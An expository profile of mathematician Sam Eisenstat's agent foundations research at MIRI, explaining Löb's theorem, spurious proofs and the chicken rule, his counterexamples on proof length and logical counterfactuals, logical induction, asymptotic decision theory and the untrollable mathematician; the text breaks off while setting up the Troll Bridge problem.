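# Sam Eisenstat: mathematical training and agent foundations research at MIRI and after

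## Mathematics at Waterloo, work at Google, and the problems MIRI was studying

Sam Eisenstat is a mathematician who works on the theory of reasoning and decision-making. He joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, in 2017. The public record of his work is limited because he is named on few papers and colleagues wrote up many of his results in their own posts.

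### Training and first job

Eisenstat studied pure mathematics at the University of Waterloo. In 2014 he competed in the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, an annual exam for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, on Waterloo's official three-person team with Daniel Spivak and Kangning (Colin) Chen. Stephen New coached them. The team came fourth, behind MIT, Harvard and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, in a competition that draws more than 400 teams, according to the University of Waterloo's *Waterloo math team wins big in the Stanley Cup of math competitions*. No Waterloo team had placed higher since the 1999 team won. Among the 4,320 individual contestants, Spivak finished in the top 25 and Eisenstat in the top 200, roughly the top 5 percent.

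MIRI's short biography, *Sam Eisenstat*, adds that he "carried out research in mathematical logic" at Waterloo, but gives no topic or supervisor. The most likely supervisor is Barbara Csima, a Waterloo professor who works on computability theory, the branch of logic that asks which problems an algorithm can solve. In her curriculum vitae, Csima (2021) lists Eisenstat among the undergraduates she supervised, from September to December 2014, on an Undergraduate Student Research Award from NSERC, Canada's science funding council. At Waterloo, this award pays for a term of full-time research. Csima gives no title for the project, and Eisenstat is not a co-author of any of the 33 papers and preprints she lists.

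After Waterloo, Eisenstat's only recorded job before MIRI was at Google, where he worked on "the automatic construction of deep learning models", according to MIRI's announcement of his hiring (MIRI, 2017). The phrase suggests software that makes neural network design choices engineers would otherwise make by hand. MIRI gave no dates, team or job title.

### What MIRI hoped to achieve

For years MIRI's homepage described its work as "foundational mathematical research to ensure smarter-than-human artificial intelligence has a positive impact". This kind of research, called agent foundations, seeks mathematical accounts of reasoning, decision and agency as groundwork for making advanced AI safe. The fullest early statement of it was *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), by the MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein. They started from the worry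 that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a very capable system would by default compete with people for them. They wanted to know how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify good goals, and how to get the agent to cooperate while its programmers correct their mistakes. Most of the agenda concerned reliability, because they saw the most questions there that they could start on immediately.

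Soares and Fallenstein wanted to start with mathematics early because they did not trust testing alone. They cited a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm had to make an oscillator (a circuit that produces a repeating signal). It turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would not have revealed this solution. They argued that people building a system smarter than themselves need to understand in advance what problem it is supposed to solve.

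Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play the game, because the position on the board does not dictate the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, a search through the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can build the whole tree, but the practical chess programs that followed relied on the idea. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess. They conceded that in technology application has often come before theory, but held that some of the theory has to come first where mistakes can kill people. The chess example makes it plausible that idealised theory can lead to practical results. It gives weaker support to the assumption that formal logic is the right place to look, and much of Eisenstat's later work depends on that assumption.

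### Peano arithmetic, Gödel and Löb

MIRI's research drew on logic because an agent that reasons about the world must eventually reason about itself. In the institute's *New report* (2015), Patrick LaVictoire explained that many MIRI papers cite a 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb because it illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that appears when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

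The usual setting is Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. The axioms cover counting, addition, multiplication and induction, the principle that if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then all natural numbers have it. PA proves, for example, that x + y always equals y + x. Numbers can also encode computer programs and the steps of a run, so if a program halts with output 5, PA proves that it does. Proofs can be encoded as numbers too, so "PA proves X" is itself a sentence of arithmetic, and PA can prove things about what PA proves.

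A system of axioms is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so saying that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent is equivalent to saying that it does not prove 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if PA is consistent, PA cannot prove that it is, even though a mathematician may be quite sure of it.

Löb's theorem extends this to every sentence. If PA proves "if PA proves X, then X", then PA proves X. So PA proves "if PA proves X, then X" only for sentences X that it proves anyway, though one would expect it to do so for every X. For example, if PA proved "if PA proves 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5", it would also prove 2 + 2 = 5, so a consistent PA cannot prove that if-then sentence. Gödel's theorem follows from this example, as noted in the online discussion of LaVictoire's *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem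 in MIRI Research*. Because 2 + 2 = 5 is false, the if-then sentence is equivalent to "PA does not prove 2 + 2 = 5", so a consistent PA cannot prove that either.

Löb's theorem can also be derived from Gödel's, which gives a quick reason to believe it. Suppose PA proves "if PA proves X, then X". Add the denial of X to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged system now proves that PA does not prove X, which amounts to proving its own consistency. Gödel's theorem also applies to the enlarged system, and only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. So the enlarged system is inconsistent, which means that PA proves X.

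### Uncertainty and "what if" about settled facts

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but the reasoner has not yet worked out. For example, the definition of pi determines the digit in decimal place 10^100, but nobody knows what that digit is. A sensible person would put the chance that it is a 7 at about one in ten. Standard probability theory does not allow that answer, because it gives probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what the reasoner knows. Soares and Fallenstein illustrated logical uncertainty with a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A reasoner may know exactly how the machine is built and still be unable to tell which chute the ball will come out of, because the machine is too complicated to follow.

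They set two tasks for a theory of this. The first was to decide how much logical structure the probabilities must respect. The standard ideal is a probability distribution over complete and consistent theories, each of which assigns truth or falsehood to every sentence without contradiction. No limited reasoner can meet this ideal, because some implications take an enormous amount of work to see. The second task was to find good starting probabilities. Hutter and colleagues had proposed an attractive set in 2013, but Sawin and Demski proved that same year that no computation can approximate it.

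Decision-making raises a harder version of the difficulty. An agent that is a deterministic program and knows its own code will do exactly one thing, but to choose well it has to ask what would happen if it did something else, which is logically impossible. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would follow if a logically determined fact, such as the output of a known program, were different. The usual rule for conditional probability doesn't help, because it divides by the probability of the action, and an agent certain that it won't take the action would be dividing zero by zero.

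The prisoner's dilemma shows that the answer matters in practice. In this game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If an agent playing against an exact copy of itself imagines changing its own move while the copy's stays fixed, it defects, and so does the copy. A good counterfactual would change the copy's move too. But Soares and Fallenstein asked what should count as a copy, such as whether the same algorithm in another programming language would qualify, or an opponent that makes the same choice only 98 percent of the time. They had no answer and listed the problem as open.

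### Spurious proofs and the chicken rule

One approach to these questions replaces "what would happen" with "what can I prove would happen". *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes such a proof-based agent. UDT is updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should do whatever its earlier self would have committed to. The universe is a program U, and the agent is a program A that runs inside it and has the source code of both. For each action a, the agent looks for a number u such that PA proves "if A outputs a, then U outputs u". It then takes the action with the highest number.

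The worked example is Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1,000. A second box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The program for the universe makes the prediction by running A. PA can then prove that taking only the second box yields $1,000,000 and that taking both yields $1,000, so the agent takes only the second box and gets the million. The agent needs no theory of causes to make this choice, and the predictor's copy of it doesn't complicate its reasoning.

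The trouble arises because an if-then sentence in logic is true whenever its "if" part is false. So once the agent can prove that it won't take some action, it can prove anything about the results of taking it. The post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Fallenstein, co-author of the 2014 agenda, with noticing the danger first. It also constructs an agent that does badly because a malicious helper gives it a valid proof.

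*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example in which an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent spends some time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. This procedure can fail without any malice, even though it seems impossible to prove that the 5 is worth more. The following argument shows how, using the sentence P, "if the agent takes the 5 it gets $5, and if it takes the 10 it gets $0".

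1. Suppose PA proves P. Given enough time the agent finds the proof, and takes the 5.
2. It then gets $5, so the part of P about the 5 is true. It does not take the 10, so the part about the 10 has a false "if" and is true as well. Hence P is true.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, because it can refer to the code of the agent and of the universe. So PA proves "if PA proves P, then P".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

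(The agent's search is finite, so a rigorous version of the argument needs a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which exists.) Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent turns down the 10 because it can prove that taking the 10 would yield nothing, and this is true only because the agent turns it down. Every line of the proof is correct, so more thinking does not help.

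Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example is rigged, because the agent takes the 5 when it finds a proof and the 10 by default. An agent that looks at short proofs first, and acts on whichever proof about both actions it finds, does take the 10 here, because the genuine proof is very short. But they reply that spurious proofs can be short too, and barely grow when the universe becomes harder to predict. If the universe is rewritten as a more convoluted program with the same behaviour, the genuine proof gets longer until the spurious one comes first, so the problem remains outside the toy case. It bothers them that nobody can say formally what "would" happen if the agent took the other bill, even though everything about this little world is known. They don't expect future machines to struggle to choose between banknotes.

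*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* adds a repair called the chicken rule as the agent's first step. The agent checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action and, if so, takes that action at once. Since the check has to cover every possible proof, the model gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops.

In the example with the two bills, PA easily proves the true sentence "if the agent takes the $10 bill, it gets $10". Suppose PA also proved the spurious sentence that taking the $10 bill yields $0. The agent cannot get both amounts, so PA would prove that the agent does not take the $10 bill. The chicken rule would then make the agent take it, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA proves only true statements, no such spurious proof exists, and the agent compares $5 with $10 and picks the larger.

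The drawback is an odd kind of counterfactual. PA cannot prove that the agent leaves the 5 alone, so some mathematical structure satisfies all of PA's axioms and has the agent taking the 5. In that structure, the agent takes it because the chicken rule fired after PA "proved" that it wouldn't. When the agent considers taking the 5, it is therefore considering a world in which PA proves something false. PA can't rule out such a world because of Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

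Demski and Garrabrant think the problem often remains even though real machines are never certain of anything. An agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the two bills can make the same spurious argument within that 95 percent. Uncertainty can also make a counterfactual well defined without making it sensible. In their example, an agent always turns left because it reasons that it could only turn right if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case terrible things would follow.

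A better use of uncertainty is to have the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, and learn from the results. One way to do this is a probabilistic version of the chicken rule, in which an agent that becomes too sure of its action takes a different one. This goes wrong when others can predict the agent. Suppose it applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer might not foresee a theft committed on a rare random impulse, and the agent might profit from it. The agent would then learn that stealing is profitable, even though an applicant whose code showed a settled policy of theft would never get the job.

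## First results with MIRI, 2015 to 2017

Eisenstat began working with MIRI about two years before the institute hired him. He took part in a workshop and posted results on MIRI's online research forum, where other participants checked them and sometimes wrote them up.

### A conjecture about the length of proofs

The chicken rule blocks spurious proofs, but it doesn't settle which consequences of an untaken action are genuine. At a MIRI workshop on decision theory in May 2015, Scott Garrabrant, later a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, suggested comparing the lengths of proofs. He conjectured that a sentence ψ is a genuine counterfactual consequence of a sentence φ if the shortest proof of "φ implies ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "φ implies not-ψ".

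The idea has some appeal. If PA can refute φ, it proves both φ → ψ and φ → ¬ψ. But a proof of φ → ψ that works forward from φ may be short, while a proof of φ → ¬ψ may have to refute φ first, which could make it much longer.

Garrabrant kept the conjecture informal on purpose. He provisionally took "much shorter" to mean about half as long, and he explained "genuine" only by examples. In Newcomb's problem, an empty second box is a genuine consequence of taking both boxes, whether or not the agent takes both. Most people at the workshop expected to refute the conjecture quickly. After many failed attempts, they nicknamed it the "Trolljecture".

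Eisenstat, who had been at the workshop, found a counterexample and posted it as a comment under Garrabrant's write-up. Fallenstein questioned one step, which seemed to need the assumption that everything PA proves is true, and pointed to an older example that also refuted the conjecture. Eisenstat filled the gap. He then published a simpler version as *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. It uses two short programs, a universe U and an agent A. Here each arrow leads from a case to the program's output:

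```
U():  A() = 2                                 →  5
      A() = 1 and PA consistent               →  10
      A() = 1 and PA inconsistent             →  0

A():  PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10"    →  1
      no such proof exists                    →  2
```

Action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent, which it is, and 0 otherwise. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove that doing so yields 10.

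Surprisingly, PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 0". The proof starts by assuming the opposite (S), that A() = 1 and U() is not 0.

1. If PA were inconsistent, action 1 would pay 0. Under S it doesn't, so PA is consistent.
2. Since A() = 1, the agent's proof search must have succeeded. So PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10".
3. A successful search is a finite computation that PA can check, so PA also proves that A() = 1, and hence that U() = 10.
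4. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove "A() = 1 implies U() = 0", because it would then prove that U outputs both 10 and 0.
5. To say that PA cannot prove this sentence is to say that PA cannot refute S, or in other words that PA together with S is consistent.
6. So PA together with S proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. Hence PA refutes S, which means that it proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 0".

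The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. If it took action 1, it would have a proof that the payoff is 10, while PA also proves that the payoff is 0.

The conjecture applies only if the opposite implication is much harder to prove, and PA cannot prove "A() = 1 implies that U() is not 0" at all. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent's search would succeed and the agent would take action 1 and get 0. PA cannot rule this case out, because it cannot prove its own consistency. Since only the original implication has a proof, the conjecture implies that the agent would have got 0 if it had taken action 1. By the same argument, PA would have been inconsistent if the agent had taken action 1.

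That seems wrong, since choosing action 1 should not make arithmetic inconsistent. One possible defence is that counterfactuals depend on what the reasoner knows. PA does not contain the information that it is consistent, so an agent reasoning in PA could perhaps treat its own choice as controlling PA's consistency. Eisenstat considered this defence in his first comment but doubted it. Ignorance would explain why the payoff of action 1 was left open in PA, but PA implies a definite payoff, and it is the wrong one. He allowed that someone might divide their belief between payoffs of 0 and 10, but it would still be odd for a theory of counterfactuals to give 0 with certainty.

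He traced the problem mainly to step 2, which infers from the agent's action that its proof search succeeded, since the agent acts because the search succeeded. The inference is valid, but it is the wrong way to work out what would happen if the agent acted. Someone who moves a barometer's needle to "storm" by hand shouldn't expect rain. Causal models called Bayesian networks handle this by cutting the links between a variable and its causes before changing its value, so that only its effects change with it. Eisenstat concluded that logic did not yet have a good equivalent. His example later developed into a better-known problem called Troll Bridge.

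The example so far compares a proof with no proof at all, but the conjecture was about proof lengths. Eisenstat therefore let the agent search only proofs up to some length n. The argument above still works, and its length grows only in proportion to log n. PA can now also prove "A() = 1 implies U() = 10", since a proof can trace the agent's run and show that it takes action 2. But every such proof is longer than n, because the agent would find any proof within the bound and take action 1. With a large enough n, the wrong counterfactual has a proof that is shorter than any proof of the right one by as large a factor as one likes.

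### The revised conjecture

Patrick LaVictoire tried to fix the idea after discussing it with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later MIRI workshop. His version, in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, gives each sentence a score that works like a probability. The score is close to 1 if the sentence has a short proof and its negation has only a much longer one, and close to 0 in the reverse case. Such scores can be informative even when the axioms contradict each other, because the shortest proof of a contradiction may be long.

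LaVictoire used this to add the fact that PA had lacked, taking as axioms both that PA is consistent and that A() = 1. These axioms contradict each other, as Eisenstat's proof shows. But deriving from them that the payoff is 10 only requires looking at the code of U, while deriving that it is not 10 requires proving Gödel's second theorem. The score therefore favours 10, the intuitive answer. LaVictoire conjectured that, for agents and universes of this logical kind, high-scoring counterfactuals would always be correct if the axioms were strong enough. He was not very confident, and hoped that a counterexample would at least be enlightening.

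Eisenstat found a counterexample, and LaVictoire added a note at the top of the post to say that this version failed too. In a conversation copied into *A new proposal for logical counterfactuals*, Eisenstat said that "there was nothing deep about my counterexample", since it is easy to write down statements that are hard to evaluate. This is a serious objection to the whole approach, because a fact can be hard to prove for reasons unrelated to whether it depends on the agent's choice.

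He considered the first counterexample more important. Proof-based agents choose by treating whatever provably follows from an action as its effect, which gives the wrong answer here. Evidential decision theory, which judges an action by the probability of each outcome given that the agent takes it, also gives the wrong answer. If a distribution assigns probability 1 to everything PA proves, it must also assign probability 1 to a payoff of 0 given action 1.

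The natural remedy is to put logical facts in an order, with PA's consistency before the agent's choice, so that the choice cannot affect it. Eisenstat found this sensible for the example but was pessimistic about a general rule. He thought it absurd that there should be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122. The order could instead depend on what the agent knows, but in some problems an agent has to imagine changes to facts it already knows. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent sees what is in the boxes before it chooses.

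### A distribution with accurate beliefs about itself

Eisenstat's other early result concerns probabilities for logical sentences. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wrote it up in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* (2015), using extensive notes from Eisenstat, and credited the result to both of them.

A reflective distribution is a probability distribution over sentences that is accurate about its own probabilities. The condition, which comes from Paul Christiano, is that whenever the probability P(φ) lies strictly between two numbers a and b, P gives probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) lies between a and b". Using intervals avoids a paradox involving the sentence "P gives this sentence a probability below one half". If the sentence's probability were 0.3, P would have to give probability 1 to the claim that it is below one half, which is the sentence itself. If it were 0.7, P would have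 to give the sentence probability 0. But if it is exactly one half, P can give probability 1 to the claim that it lies between 0.49 and 0.51, or in any narrower interval around one half, while leaving it uncertain whether the value is below one half.

Christiano had shown that reflective distributions exist, but in his construction P was an extra symbol added to the language. He asked whether an ordinary formula could define a distribution that is reflective about that formula. This is harder because the base theory, such as PA or set theory, might prove something about the formula's distribution that conflicts with what reflection requires.

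Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen solved this with a rule similar to the chicken rule. Their formula first searches for a proof in the base theory that the distribution does not follow some pattern, where a pattern confines the probabilities of finitely many sentences to small intervals. If it finds such a proof, it makes the distribution follow that pattern. The base theory could then prove that this had happened, contradicting the first proof. So if the base theory is consistent, the search never finds a proof, and the theory cannot rule out any such pattern.

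The second part of the formula picks the distribution itself, using Kakutani's fixed point theorem. This theorem concerns rules that assign a set of points to each point of a suitable space. If the sets are never empty, contain every point between any two of their members, and vary without sudden jumps, then some point belongs to its own set. Here the points are coherent distributions, which obey the laws of probability and give probability 1 to the base theory. The set assigned to a distribution P contains every coherent distribution that would describe the formula's output accurately if that output were P. A distribution that belongs to its own set therefore describes the output accurately when it is itself the output, and the formula outputs one such distribution.

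The hiding step keeps the sets from being empty. The base theory can't refute any finite pattern, so it is consistent with the full description "the formula outputs P". Some complete, consistent theory therefore contains both, and a distribution that gives probability 1 to everything in that theory belongs to the set.

The first version of the formula needs set theory to pick out the fixed point. The final version is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on each probability to any desired precision, although it may never be clear that they have settled. One can hardly do better, because no program can compute a coherent distribution over PA outright. Such a program could be used to separate the sentences PA proves from those it refutes, which no algorithm can do.

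Benson-Tilsen called the method "technical and not fundamental". Its weakness comes from the hiding step, which prevents an agent's base theory from proving almost anything useful about the agent's own beliefs. One reason to want an explicit formula was to make concrete reasoning about those beliefs possible within the base theory. A commenter was less worried, arguing that the distribution could still learn about itself from observation as long as it didn't start out certain of falsehoods. The commenter thought the next step was a distribution that gives some probability to its own reflection principle.

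### Logical induction

In September 2016 MIRI released a more practical method for handling self-knowledge. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen with Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, described a program that gives probabilities to logical sentences and improves them over time. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) compares the setting to watching a community of mathematicians and programmers and guessing which claims they will prove, such as claims about whether a piece of software has a bug.

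Logical induction treats each sentence as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share that day. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits by trading with it while risking only a limited amount. If the reasoner kept pricing "this digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents, a trader could keep profiting by selling those shares, so the price has to approach 10 cents for distant digits that nobody can predict efficiently.

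Sentences about the reasoner's own prices raise the old paradox again. Suppose a sentence says that its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy whenever the price was below 50 and sell otherwise, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues required traders to change their orders gradually as prices change, which guarantees a stable price. Their reasoner's knowledge of itself is only approximate, but an ordinary program can compute its prices, though far too slowly for practical use.

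The paper's acknowledgments thank Eisenstat, who was not an author, and twelve other people for "valuable comments and discussions". This acknowledgment is also the documented connection between his work and that of Taylor, who co-wrote the paper.

He soon asked whether averaging the prices of two logical inductors always produces another logical inductor. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* shows that it does not. The counterexample uses a series of sentences, each stating that the first inductor prices that same sentence below 50 cents. The first inductor's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents. A second inductor, built to withstand traders with more computing time, can compute the first one's prices and so determine which sentences are true. Its prices approach $1 for the true sentences and $0 for the false ones, so the averages approach 75 and 25 cents. A trader can then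 buy the true sentences at about 75 cents and sell the false ones at about 25, making about 25 cents a share indefinitely.

Eisenstat also did most of the work on an unpublished proof about a looser version of the logical induction criterion. As a collaborator remembered it, any method that meets the looser criterion regardless of the order in which theorems arrive also meets the original criterion, so loosening it admits fewer new methods than one might expect.

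The paper left the problem of counterfactuals unsolved. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, mathematicians could say sensible things about what would follow if it were false. A logical inductor might also do this while a question is open, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee it. *Counterfactual Induction* later used proof length again, in a variant of logical induction, to address the problem despite the two counterexamples.

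### Asymptotic decision theory

A logical inductor estimates probabilities but doesn't choose actions. *Asymptotic Decision Theory*, a paper from late 2016, was an attempt to build a decision-maker on top of one. MIRI lists it among Eisenstat's past work with the institute. Someone else later recalled helping to invent the theory, and it is unclear who contributed what.

*Where does ADT go wrong* describes the theory's two parts. The first part uses a model of the decision problem with an open slot for the agent's strategy. It plugs each available strategy into the slot, gets the expected payoff from the logical inductor, and copies the best strategy. Because the model supplies the counterfactuals, the agent never has to work out what would follow from an action it knows it won't take. The second part chooses the model. It discards any model whose prediction for the agent doesn't match the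 payoffs the agent gets, and picks the most optimistic of the rest. If that model predicts payoffs that are too high, the agent's actual payoffs eventually rule it out.

This approach solves the Agent Simulates Predictor problem, in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. In the version in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018), action 2 pays $1,000. Whichever action it takes, the agent also receives $1,000,000 multiplied by the probability that the predictor gave to action 1. An agent that learns from rare random experiments settles on action 2 and loses the million, because the predictor can't foresee the experiments and action 2 always seems to bring an extra $1,000. Asymptotic decision theory instead compares "always take action 1" with "always take action 2". The predictor can foresee either policy, so the agent takes action 1 and gets the million.

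In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. *Where does ADT go wrong* argues that two agents using asymptotic decision theory (ADT) would crash, because each would adopt a model in which its opponent gives way on seeing a driver who never swerves. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* disputes this, arguing that after enough crashes the model's predictions would no longer match the payoffs and the agent would drop it. The discussion that followed didn't settle the matter, which seemed to depend on whether the theory allows models that treat two agents differently even though they always act alike.

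The 2018 write-up also identified a mistake that no one could fix. The paper contained a theorem that the first part of the agent does at least as well as every strategy on its list. But suppose the agent earns 1 for making the same move as an opponent who always chooses between two moves with the same odds as the agent. Always playing either move would earn 1 every time, so the agent rates them equally and plays each half the time. The opponent does the same, and their moves match only half the time. The agent's optimism also requires a finite list of models. With an infinite list, it could keep pressing a button that gives electric shocks, because there would always be another model in which the next press brings a reward.

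### The hiring

On 31 March 2017 MIRI announced that it had hired Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff, both from Google, as research fellows. They were its first new research fellows since 2015 and were to start in the first half of April. The announcement listed *Asymptotic Decision Theory*, the reflective distribution and the first counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture among Eisenstat's earlier work. MIRI described him as especially interested in analogies between theories of logical uncertainty and Bayesian reasoning, the standard way of updating probabilities on evidence. Herreshoff had attended MIRI's first research workshop and was one of Christiano's co-authors on the 2013 paper that introduced the reflection condition.

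## Research fellow at MIRI, 2017 to 2024

Eisenstat worked at MIRI from April 2017 until the institute closed its agent foundations team in 2024. Two of his results from these years are well documented because Abram Demski, a colleague and co-author of *Embedded Agency*, wrote them up. One is about how a reasoner should learn from proofs, and the other is about how an agent should think about actions it doesn't take.

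### The untrollable mathematician

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a probability for every possibility and discards the possibilities that new evidence rules out. Logical induction replaced this method with a market, and Demski had found a reason to think the Bayesian method could not work for mathematics. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, he showed that someone can "troll" such a reasoner, pushing its beliefs up and down without limit, by telling it only true statements in a carefully chosen order.

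Suppose a computer program assigns the probabilities and gives 80 percent to a sentence φ that nobody has proved or refuted. The troll looks for a theorem B to which the program assigns a probability of at most 50 percent given φ. Such a theorem always exists. Otherwise we could separate theorems from refutable sentences by checking which ones the program makes more than 50 percent likely given φ, and no algorithm can separate the two. The troll then announces "φ implies B", which is true because B is. The announcement eliminates the cases in which φ is true and B is false, which make up at least half of φ's probability, and leaves the cases in which φ is false. The odds on φ therefore fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1 or lower. After ten such announcements they are at most 1 to 256, or about 0.4 percent. Doing the same with not-φ pushes the odds back up.

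This version of the proof is mainly Garrabrant's. Demski had hoped to avoid the problem by having the reasoner update on "PA proves B" instead of on B. That makes fewer sentences vulnerable, but a troll can still make the probabilities of some sentences swing forever, coming as close as it likes to 0 and to 1. Something similar may happen to human mathematicians. For example, someone may doubt the axiom of choice after learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that one can cut a ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Demski worried more about reasoners who mislead themselves by looking at proofs in an unlucky order than about malicious informants.

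Someone at MIRI suggested that the reasoner was ignoring the source of its information. A person who sees balls from a ball pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether someone picked them at random or chose them by colour. Demski didn't know how to model this. Eisenstat found a simple way, which Demski published in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018), drawing heavily on Eisenstat's notes:

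1. Choose a distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability.
2. Draw sentences from μ one after another, forever, rejecting any that contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies". A computer can always check for this kind of contradiction, whereas contradictions that depend on the axioms of arithmetic may take arbitrarily long to find.
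3. Treat the resulting list as the order in which nature announces facts. The probability of φ is the chance that it appears somewhere on the list.
4. When someone proves φ and it is the nth fact to arrive, update on "the nth announcement is φ".

Demski had already proposed drawing sentences this way. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the order of the draws as the order of the announcements, so that the reasoner has beliefs about what it will hear next.

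This limits what a troll can do. As long as the announcements so far don't settle φ, the next one could be φ itself, and the chance of that is at least μ(φ), so the probability of φ can't fall below μ(φ). The next announcement could also be not-φ, which would rule φ out, so the probability of φ can't rise above 1 − μ(not-φ). If μ gives 5 percent each to φ and not-φ, the probability of φ stays between 5 and 95 percent until something settles it, so the ten announcements that took the ordinary Bayesian down to 0.4 percent can't take this reasoner below 5 percent.

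A toy language with five sentences shows how the updating works. The sentences are p, not-p, q, not-q and "p implies q", and μ gives each a probability of 20 percent. Before any announcement, the probability of p is about 44 percent. If the first announcement is "p implies q", the other four sentences can still add information, and each is equally likely to come next. If the next one is p, p is true. If it is not-p or not-q, p is false. If it is q, p has an even chance of being true. The probability of p is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2, or 37.5 percent. The announcement still counts as evidence against p, because not-q now rules p out. A full language has endless implications for a troll to announce, but none of them removes the chance that p comes next.

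The beliefs also converge, even about sentences that nobody ever settles. Suppose μ gives such a sentence a probability of 1 percent. The probabilities in μ add up to 1, so some finite set of sentences containing it has all but 0.05 percent of the total. Whatever nature has announced so far, the reasoner gives at least a 95 percent chance that the draws will settle the sentence before they leave this set. A finite set allows only finitely many combinations of true and false, so the announcements eventually rule out every combination they ever will. After that, news can affect the sentence only through the remaining 5 percent, and a larger finite set makes that remainder as small as one likes. The final beliefs depend on which facts nature announces but not on their order. If nature eventually announces every theorem of PA, the final beliefs form a coherent distribution over complete theories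 that extend PA.

MIRI (2018) valued the result because it gave a Bayesian solution to one of the problems that had led researchers to develop non-Bayesian methods. The institute also called the result and some other recent work "relatively small" compared with two papers it was about to release. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), Garrabrant rated the result as "weak-to-modest progress" and counted it among those of 2017, when Eisenstat found it.

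That modest score seems fair. At most 100 sentences can have a μ of 1 percent or more, so a troll can still move the probability of almost any sentence across nearly the whole range. The reasoner also never detects the troll, because it expects the next announcement to come from μ however slanted the earlier ones have been. It doesn't look for patterns either, so nothing guarantees that it will learn, as a logical inductor does, to give about 10 percent to "this distant digit of pi is a 7". Demski still considered logical induction the gold standard, but thought that further work in Eisenstat's direction might get more desirable properties out of simple sampling processes.

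### Troll Bridge

In April 2017, the month Eisenstat arrived, Garrabrant described a problem with using logical inductors to make decisions. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), an agent chooses between $5 and $10 by comparing the prices of conditional bets, which the market cancels and refunds if their condition is false. A trader with most of the market's money bets that the agent will do badly if it takes the $10. The agent therefore takes the $5, the trader gets its money back, and the same thing happens the next day.

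Eisenstat commented that this case has a solution, because the agent can prove what each bill is worth and assign probability 1 to what it has proved. He was more interested in decisions whose consequences an agent can't prove in time and has to learn by generalising from experience. A reader suggested forcing the market to give each action some minimum probability. Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't help, because the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes actually takes the 10.

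Garrabrant's example shows that an agent may lack evidence about an action it never takes, while in Eisenstat's own problem the agent has what looks like conclusive proof against such an action. Eisenstat's problem grew out of his 2015 counterexample about proof lengths and became widely known through Demski's post *Troll Bridge* (2019). Demski credited Eisenstat with all the results and most of the informal interpretation, and tentatively credited the story to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Eisenstat's co-author on the reflective distribution.

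An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the basic version, a dumb reason means that the agent's logic, PA, is inconsistent. The payoffs are:

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The agent crosses and PA is consistent | +10 |
| The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent | −10 |
| The agent doesn't cross | 0 |

This is a proof-based agent, so it takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. If it finds no useful proof, it stays where it is. The following argument then works in PA.

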